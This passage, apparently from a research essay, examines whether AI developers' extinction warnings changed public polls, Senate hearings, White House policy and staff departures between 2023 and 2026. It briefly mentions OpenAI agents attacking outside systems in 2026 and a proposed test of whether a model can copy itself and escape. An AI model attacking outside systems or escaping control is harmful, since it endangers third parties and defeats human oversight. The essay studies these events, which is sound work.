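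AP-NORC and the *Economist* asked people to judge the pace of AI, but not what anyone should do about it. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to continue, perhaps because she expects China to continue. In these two polls, 54% and 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but in CBS's poll only 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Among Democrats the figures were 76%, 82% and 68%. Comparisons between different polls are rough, but the gap among Republicans is what one would expect if some of them think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to continue.

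In a poll reported in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 73% of respondents thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important. This is some evidence that Amodei's argument about authoritarian rivals has not persuaded most of the public, though the question's wording favors the first answer, since few people would tell a pollster that they oppose developing AI responsibly.

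Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. Someone who says she is "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely or only that it would be terrible. Quinnipiac's question was especially easy to agree with, because it asked about future systems that could "potentially" threaten survival. The difference between its 73% and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 therefore does not show that fear rose sharply. Fewer people agree when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

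### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

A better test is to ask the same question before and after a warning. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in the September poll, which began five days after Amodei's essay. Reuters reported this as a new high.

The rise could easily be chance. Each poll reached only a sample of Americans, so the difference between two polls will vary somewhat even if nobody changes her mind. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Reuters gave a sample of 1,277 for September but no figure for August. If the August sample was the same size, the standard error of the difference is:

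√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

Researchers usually rule out chance only when a difference is at least about twice its standard error, so the rise would have had to be nearly four points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Even with 4,000 people in the August sample, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and a three-point rise would still fall just short. The calculation also treats the polls as simple random samples, but pollsters weight their results to match the population, which usually increases the uncertainty.

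The figures are therefore consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. The question is also about AI's present effect on society, which people may judge by changes in jobs or electricity bills. A reader who accepted all of Amodei's warnings about future systems could still think today's chatbots do more good than harm.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found even less movement. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. The pollsters describe these figures as little changed from March. Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos, the OpenAI incident, Coxon's resignation and three of Amodei's policy appeals and interviews all came between the two polls. But with samples of about 1,200 people, the polls could miss a change of up to about five points.

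The best evidence on the earlier part of 2026 comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the Center surveyed mostly the same people twice, which removes much of the chance variation that comes from drawing a new sample. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. Among those who took part twice, it fell by 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. So Anthropic's decision about Mythos in April and Anthropic and Amodei's published warnings in June did not produce a large increase in general pessimism about AI.

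Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area did rise, from 48.9% to 60.6%, far more than chance would explain. The survey could therefore evidently detect a large shift in opinion. People may react more to a data centre that could raise their electricity bills than to a warning about machines they have never seen.

Fear of extinction may have risen more than these general measures suggest. In September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. The overall share must therefore have been higher than the 43% of June 2025, unless moderates were much less worried than both groups. The rise could have happened at any time in the roughly 15 months between the two polls. A YouGov poll in early August 2026, after the news of the incident but before the resignations and essays of September, would have helped to separate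 their effects.

### Whether fear of AI has become partisan

If the backlash and polarisation that Amodei described happened among the public, people who reacted against the warnings of 2023 and 2024 should have become less worried about AI, and the views of Democrats and Republicans should have diverged.

The table shows how Republicans and Democrats answered at different times. In 2023 they hardly differed. Republicans were slightly more likely to think that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), which describes a YouGov survey of registered voters.

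| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten human existence | August 2023 | 75% | 78% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity* | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Use of AI is moving too quickly | January 2026 | 64% | 54% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
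| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity† | September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity* | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| US companies should slow down or stop | September 2026 | 68% | 41% |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

*Liberals and conservatives. †People who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024.

Amodei's January 2026 claim about polarisation described opinion on AI policy better than opinion on AI's dangers. In early 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on whether the government had done too little about AI, but by only seven on whether AI's impact would be negative. Fox News' January poll, which Hendrix includes in his comparison, found a ten-point gap on whether the use of AI was moving too quickly.

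By autumn, the partisan gap over AI's danger had also grown. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap varies with the question asked. Harris and Trump voters were only ten points apart on Politico's risk question, and were equally likely to think the destruction of humanity almost certain. But the choice of question does not easily explain the shift on YouGov's repeated question about extinction, where conservatives started three points above liberals and ended 17 below them.

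The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' concern hardly changed, which doesn't fit well with a lasting backlash. A temporary backlash is possible, since concern among all Americans dropped to 36% in late 2024 and conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again. YouGov would need to publish results by ideology for each year to show whether they did.

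Liberals' fear of AI may have grown more because of politicians than because of Amodei. Hendrix, citing *Washington Post* reporting, notes that President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown and that Democrats attacked him for it in the midterm elections. On Zaller's theory, attentive liberals would then become more worried about AI because their own side told them to be. But Amodei's warning could have started this process by giving the politicians something to disagree about. A poll of the public cannot distinguish that indirect effect from persuasion by his essay.

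*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. A warning about human control of AI might still reach people in both parties, provided they haven't already formed an opinion of the person giving it.

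### How much attention people paid

Amodei wanted attention more than agreement, but he got little attention until the summer of 2026. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high, only about 2% thought extinction likely and did, roughly a third of those who ranked AI that high.

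People who considered AI a top issue were thus not much more likely than other voters to expect extinction. This estimate is uncertain because of rounding, but it suggests that most people who considered AI a top issue did so for other reasons, such as jobs. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a higher priority.

The September warnings reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some had probably seen only a headline, since people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. But the figure makes it harder to argue that opinion barely changed because people hadn't heard the warnings. Finding out whether these people also came to see AI as a more important issue would require repeating the question that Jain's magazine, *The Argument*,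 asked in the spring.

In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could cause human extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, MarketingProfs reports. They had probably heard more warnings than other people, and the warnings may have persuaded them, but people who already feared AI also had a reason to read about it. Frequent users tended to be less pessimistic. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of the heaviest users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month.

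Search interest in the phrase "AI extinction" remained low after the 2023 statements. A typical reader seems to have seen the headline, perhaps agreed with it, and moved on. But searches for that phrase capture only some of the interest. Someone alarmed by Altman's testimony might have searched for his name or asked ChatGPT about the danger instead.

News organisations decide which warnings most people hear, and they have long relied on the industry for stories about AI. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers all AI news, so it doesn't show whom reporters now quote about extinction.

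In September 2026, Reuters, Landymore and The Express Tribune each reported a poll on public fear of AI and named or described people who had given warnings, all of whom ran an AI company, worked for one or had just left one. Three short articles are a tiny sample, and reporters had an obvious reason to mention Anthropic that month because its staff and chief executive were in the news. Still, if developers had kept quiet, reporters might have asked university researchers, whom the public trusts more than company executives, to explain the OpenAI incident. Americans might then have heard a similar warning from more credible people, or the story might have received less coverage and fewer people would have heard any warning.

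## Testimony, officials and legislators

Legislators can question a developer's chief executive under oath, ask what he means and compare his answers with those of other witnesses. Transcripts record the legislators' reactions. The two Senate hearings of 2023 are especially useful evidence because they took place before AI risk had become a partisan issue.

### What senators heard in May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, already knew Altman's most alarming statement when Altman testified on 16 May. He read aloud Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023). He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called mass unemployment his own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied at length about jobs and did not correct him. Gary Marcus,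 a cognitive scientist who also testified, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman said he feared significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed this out.

Blumenthal interpreted one of the plainest statements of extinction risk by any AI executive as a warning about unemployment. A warning can do little to make catastrophic risk more credible if the listener thinks it is about a danger he already worries about.

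Altman was more specific about remedies. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests (such as whether a model can copy itself and escape), and independent audits. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the rules should cover. Altman said the easiest dividing line was the computing power used in training, but he preferred to define it by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents.

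Several senators were surprised to hear a company ask to be regulated. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large corporations ever having come to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants and wanted an agency that could take a company's licence away. Graham was much harder on Christina Montgomery of IBM, who opposed a new agency, than on Altman, who welcomed one. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman's warnings about his own industry seem to have led senators to see him as someone who could help govern it. Marcus told the same hearing that badly designed rules could shut out small companies while changing little else.

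### Amodei's testimony in July

Amodei testified ten weeks later with two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His main warning was more precise than Altman's (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and Amodei said models at the time could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years.

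He asked for a secure supply of AI chips, compulsory safety tests before release, and money for research on how to test. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly. He said Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials, all of whom had found the results "disquieting".

Blumenthal sounded more worried than he had in May. His opening statement mentioned "human extinction", a stronger phrase than Amodei's opening reference to models that might threaten humanity. Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was scary, and that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced their nightmares because it was objective and based on facts. This is about the strongest evidence of a credibility effect that a transcript can provide. But two of the three witnesses were professors, and Blumenthal noted that many other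 experts had described the same threat. The one-sentence statement on extinction had also appeared between the two hearings.

In the same speech, Blumenthal called AI's progress an "inexorable flow of development" that was real even if people condemned or regretted it. In May, Senator Cory Booker had said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Marcus answered that more genies were still to come, such as machines that improve themselves, and that people might never want to build some of them. Blumenthal thus expressed both more fear and a belief that AI's progress was unstoppable, as one would expect if the warnings had had both effects on him. But neither senator attributed this belief to a developer, and anyone who had watched ChatGPT spread could have reached the same conclusion.

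Other members of the subcommittee showed less interest in catastrophe. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. He later raised the danger of relying on chips from Taiwan, and also brought up the Kenyan contractors who had screened disturbing material for OpenAI for less than four dollars an hour. He said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked how musicians would make a living.

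The two leading senators also described the hearing differently afterwards. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) listed the role of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved abroad. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office led with his warning to "beware of what it will do". Both men wanted to regulate AI, but Hawley's reasons had little to do with Amodei's warning.

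### Following an idea from testimony to law

Researchers can use process tracing to find out whether testimony influenced a later decision. They set out the steps by which a speaker could have affected the decision, then look for the evidence each step should have left, such as a meeting, a memo or a phrase copied into a draft bill. Some evidence can rule out an explanation. For example, a senator who proposed licensing AI before he had heard of Altman did not get the idea from him. Other evidence is rare but nearly conclusive, such as an unusual mistake that appears in both the testimony and the bill.

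Altman's testimony may have helped build Senate support for AI licensing. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that senators' support for a federal AI agency echoed his testimony. Less than four months after he spoke, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative framework that included licensing under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023).

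Altman was not the only person proposing a regulator or licences for AI. Senator Peter Welch told the May hearing that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, and Marcus and Bengio both favoured licences. According to CSET, its executive director raised the licensing of AI software with a House committee in June. Altman may have made the idea more respectable, since it is hard to call a rule hostile to industry when the industry's best-known executive asks for it, but the framework might have looked much the same without him.

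The framework's other aims were to make companies legally accountable for harm, defend national security and international competition, promote transparency, and protect consumers and children. The two senators already supported most of these aims. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but Congress did not enact the framework.

The table follows four ideas from the hearings into later documents.

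| Idea | Developer's position in 2023 | Others who supported it | Where it reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence from an oversight body | Altman proposed it | Welch, Graham, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 |
| Special duties above a threshold of computing power | Altman called it the easiest option | Researchers in AI policy | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 |
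| Outside tests before release | Altman and Amodei proposed them | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | President Trump's executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) |
| Compulsory reports of dangerous incidents | Amodei agreed when Blumenthal raised it | Blumenthal, Bengio, Russell | California's SB 53, 2025 |

The main weakness of process tracing here is that in every row, other people supported the idea too. When many people make the same proposal, the record can show that it spread but not whose version mattered. A developer's warning can also reach legislators through someone else, in different words. Altman told the senators in May that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". In July, Bengio quoted him as saying it could go terribly wrong. A legislator who picked up the stronger phrase from Bengio would be repeating a developer's warning but crediting an academic.

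Amodei's biological timeline is easier to trace because it was more distinctive. Blumenthal mentioned a two-year horizon for the worst biological dangers before Amodei spoke, evidently because he had read the written testimony. This shows that the claim reached him, but not that it affected a decision. Biden's order addressed biological risks, but Altman had also raised them in May, and biosecurity experts had their own contacts in government. Bruce Reed, then the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had also given Biden plenty to worry about.

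Public records also leave out some of the influence. Anthropic's private briefings may have persuaded more officials than its testimony did, because officials can ask naive questions in private and see material that a company would not publish. Researchers would need officials' notes or candid interviews with them to find out.

### What surveys of officials show

Researchers can measure a change in officials' views by repeating a survey, while transcripts can only suggest one. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, and 504 a year later.

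| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points, about six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Support rose within both parties, and the second sample had slightly more Republicans than the first, so the increase did not come simply from surveying more Democrats.

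The timing makes it hard to credit Altman or Amodei with much of the change. The second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, so some officials answered before Altman testified, others answered after the statement on extinction appeared, and all of them answered before Amodei testified. The questions about AI's effects included surveillance, jobs and mental health, and an official could become more pessimistic about any of these without thinking about extinction. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT's release, while accepting that they cannot rule out other influences.

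The survey data could help separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. If the 2023 answers are dated, a researcher could compare officials who replied before 16 May with those who replied after 30 May. People who answer promptly may differ from those who need reminders, and only a week's replies came in before Altman spoke. But a sharp rise after either date would be some evidence that the warnings mattered, since ChatGPT had been available throughout the survey.

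Local officials are also a poor proxy for senators. In the two surveys combined, 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make them. Officials who do not expect to vote on AI regulation can support it without facing political consequences.

Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and it concerned uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Researchers therefore judge federal legislators' views mostly from their public statements. They could count references to human extinction from AI in Congress and other countries' parliaments, and note whom each speaker cites. If executives' warnings are influential, legislators should cite executives more often than academics or incidents, especially in the weeks after a warning. Citations are an imperfect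 guide to influence, since a politician may get the idea from an aide but cite Amodei because he is famous.

The bills that legislators introduced also indicate what worried them. Developers warned Congress about extinction in 2023, but most of that year's lawmaking on AI dealt with other matters. According to Hatz and colleagues, federal bills related to AI rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and state legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. The 14 that states enacted mostly dealt with matters such as police use of AI, privacy and faked political advertisements.

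### Amodei's own assessment

Amodei has been fairly modest about his influence. In June 2026 he wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a laissez-faire approach. He and others expected AI to reshape all of politics within a few years, but people who looked only at its existing abilities saw something more like a new app or a cryptocurrency. He acknowledged that even willing legislators would have struggled, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. By his account, the evidence became "undeniable" only in the few months before June, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. He wrote that many policymakers had since become more open to acting.

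If this is right, one demonstration achieved more than three years of warnings. But Amodei has a reason to tell the story this way, since it implies that his warnings were correct and his listeners were slow to accept them. The senators' remarks in 2023 suggest that they already saw AI as more than another app. Graham called it perhaps the most transformative technology ever, and Blumenthal told Amodei that superhuman AI was no longer science fiction. They seem to have believed much of the warning and still failed to pass a law. Amodei's account explains why officials might doubt the warnings better than it explains why those who believed them did not act. Blumenthal, Hawley and Durbin all reminded their colleagues that Congress had also failed to regulate social media, where the harms had been visible for years.

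Some state legislators acted before Mythos. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws require much less than the testing he asked Congress for in 2023, but they show that legislators did not always need a visible disaster to act.

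Warning and demonstration also overlap, because officials first learned about Mythos's abilities largely from Anthropic, which chose what to publish and whom to brief. But Anthropic's technology partners could check the evidence, whereas a senator in 2023 could not test a prediction about biological weapons in 2026.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's support for state laws brought it into conflict with the Trump administration. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published a speech saying he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading and comparing advanced systems to a mysterious creature. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that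 was hurting start-ups.

Amodei published a reply a week later. He stressed Anthropic's agreement with the administration, citing the company's praise for the White House's AI plan and its contract with the Department of Defense. He pointed out that SB 53's main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so the law was unlikely to crush start-ups, many of which were Anthropic's customers. He also argued that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of policy rather than politics.

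The exemption answers part of the accusation, though Sacks could reply that larger competitors still have to comply, or that the rules might later be extended to exempt companies. His claim that Anthropic was principally responsible is harder to defend. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the California legislature in 2024. Anthropic had asked him to weaken that bill, and gave it only lukewarm support after he did. So Wiener wanted to regulate frontier developers before Anthropic fully endorsed his proposals.

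Sacks and Amodei both had some reason to exaggerate Anthropic's influence. Sacks wanted to present state laws as the work of one self-interested firm, and Amodei wanted to show that Anthropic had achieved something for safety. Both accounts largely leave out the possibility that legislators reached their own conclusions.

### The White House in the autumn of 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that two days later President Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the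 technology.

Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared fear of AI to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, which seems inconsistent with calling the risks a hoax. Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the debate over AI safety in personal terms.

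Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, recounts that Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want the government to regulate them. The same thing had puzzled Durbin in 2023. He saw a company's request for rules as a historic departure from its usual interests and wanted to know what had changed. Trump found the request suspicious, and Sacks had alleged a hidden motive a year earlier.

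Trump's position then softened somewhat. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

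By November he was treating the danger as something to manage, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a hoax. But he opposed strict rules almost as much as before, and his condition about China resembles Amodei's argument about authoritarian rivals.

Some Democrats then called for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules, including mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. The timing suggests Amodei's influence, but mandatory testing had been on the Senate's agenda since 2023, and Van Hollen's remark contains none of the details peculiar to Amodei's essay, such as outside evaluators working inside each company. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, had called in December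 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, long before Amodei wanted to slow AI development.

### Warnings, incidents and elections

Developers' warnings, AI incidents and electoral politics could each explain why officials took AI risk more seriously in 2026. The three explanations lead to somewhat different expectations.

The federal record fits poorly with the idea that warnings were the main cause of shifts in officials' positions. If they were, officials should have shifted soon after the strongest warnings, and those who trusted the speaker should have shifted most. Congress heard detailed warnings in 2023 but passed no comprehensive law. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The president immediately responded to Amodei's September essay by denying that the danger existed.

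If incidents were the main reason officials changed their positions on AI risk, even officials who disliked the people issuing warnings should have changed theirs. The first half of 2026 fits this fairly well. In June, two months after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, the Trump administration asked companies to submit models for testing, even though its AI adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. But incidents don't explain everything, since Trump still called the danger a hoax in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems over the summer.

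Electoral politics could explain the hoax posts and the later softening. Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November, polls showed most of them wanted AI to slow down, and Democrats were attacking Trump for resisting. Those pressures might well lead a president to announce a task force in October. If he cared only about votes, he should have lost interest in guardrails after the election. His speech of 19 November is ambiguous, because he rejected robust regulation but still said AI needed careful management.

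The incidents, the election and the developers' warnings probably contributed in different ways. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. The incidents seem to have done the most to make the problem hard to ignore, and the election gave politicians a reason to take positions on it. The warnings had put proposals such as licensing and outside testing on the agenda years earlier, with considerable help from academics and legislators. On this reading, developers influenced which measures officials chose more than whether officials acted. The timing of the June order is the best evidence for this view, though details of the deliberations behind the order could prove it wrong.

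### Whether one company's warning makes the risk partisan

When people associate a warning mainly with one company, politicians can respond to the company instead of the risk. A politician who considers Anthropic a partisan opponent has a reason to reject its claims without examining them, and attentive voters in their party may follow. Trump's comparison with climate change offered Republicans a familiar cue about which side to take.

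The survey of local officials gives some indirect support to this worry. In 2022, Democratic officials were 32 percentage points more likely than Republican officials to want the government to regulate AI. In 2023, when those warning about AI included rival executives and academics and no company stood out, the gap was 16 points, mostly because Republican officials had shifted towards regulation. Among the public in 2026, with Anthropic at the centre of the argument, the gap between the parties was wide.

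But much else changed between 2023 and 2026. A different party held the White House, AI companies had built close ties with the new administration, and Anthropic had clashed with the government over military uses of its models as well as over safety. Officials could also have divided over regulation without Anthropic's influence, since Republicans usually want less regulation. Hatz and colleagues found that even in their surveys the parties differed more over policy than over what AI would do.

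Republicans who distrust technology companies can come to the same concern in their own way. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would look for signs that people might lose control of the models. Hawley had spent the July 2023 hearing warning about corporate power. If he came to fear loss of control as well, he did so without trusting the companies any more than before, which suggests that a politician can accept a developer's warning and still see the developer as part of the problem.

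A warning may become partisan even when several companies give it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, but President Trump still called the idea a conspiracy, even though Musk had spent heavily to elect him in 2024.

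## Staff, rivals, investors and users

Poll respondents can agree that AI is dangerous without acting on it. Employees, rival companies, investors and users have to decide what to do about the danger, so their conduct might reveal acceptance of a developer's warnings that polls miss. But people usually have several reasons for what they do. An engineer may join Anthropic for its caution, its salaries or its research, and outsiders can't tell which from the fact that she joined.

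### Why safety-minded people join

If warnings normalise building AI, we would expect some people who think it could kill everyone to be willing to help build it, and to explain this by saying that their employer is careful or that someone will build it anyway. If warnings mainly make the danger credible, we would expect such people to avoid working for AI developers or to leave them.

Amodei thinks Anthropic's caution helps it recruit. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

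He has an obvious interest in telling this story, which is also weak evidence of normalisation. People who turned down other AI companies were already willing to work in the industry, so Anthropic's reputation changed only which company employed them. The critics' charge is about people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry. Evan Hubinger may be an example, since he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, before joining Anthropic. But he may have moved to study frontier models directly, which a small nonprofit could not offer.

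Employees defend their work in several ways. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped in a race. As he describes it, less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which try to make AI systems do what people intend. He described the teams' goal as preparing for the possibility that OpenAI would build systems smarter than most humans.

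An employee who accepts Amodei's argument that the size of the risk depends on what people do can see her job as a way to reduce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, the belief that their work reduces the risk would keep worried employees building something they should have refused to build.

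### Why they leave

Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei in 2023, asked employees who prioritize safety to quit in an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He granted that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also admitted that he had once minimised the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Employees with the same motive might welcome a chief executive's warnings as a reason to stay. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and the letter invites readers to join that effort.

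The fear of being replaced by someone worse makes more sense for one person deciding alone than for hundreds of specialists leaving together, because a company would struggle to replace them all. OpenAI's history gives some support to both sides. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 were left. He put this down to people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. OpenAI kept releasing new models, which suggests that losing safety staff does not slow a developer down, but it also supports Bengio's point that having them there had not slowed it much.

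Some who left OpenAI rejected the whole AI race. Steven Adler called it a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), and Saunders said he did not want to work for the "Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). Others went to a developer they considered more careful. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month. Critics would expect such a move if Anthropic's reputation keeps worried people in the industry, though Leike may simply have thought he could do better safety research there.

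David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is especially informative because he led the writing of its safety reports. He spent three and a half years at the company and led the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Like warnings, such reports can reassure people by showing that somebody has studied the dangers. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

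The man responsible for the reports no longer found OpenAI's approach reassuring. But he blamed the company's culture and pointed to failures such as the Hugging Face incident, so his departure is poor evidence that executives' warnings persuade insiders. Newspapers also rarely report decisions to stay, so we can't infer what most safety-minded employees do from a few prominent departures.

The clearest sign of normalisation among staff is the fatalism that Jacob Coxon described after leaving Anthropic. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon said his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. They had come to see building dangerous systems as inevitable. But they could observe the race through their own work, so they had little need of an essay by Amodei to learn about it.

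Many employees also believe that governments could change the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to stop. Two months later, Amodei, a chief executive, published an essay with nearly the same title, so ideas may have passed from the staff to him. That makes it harder to attribute the staff's beliefs to his warnings.

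### What moves AI researchers

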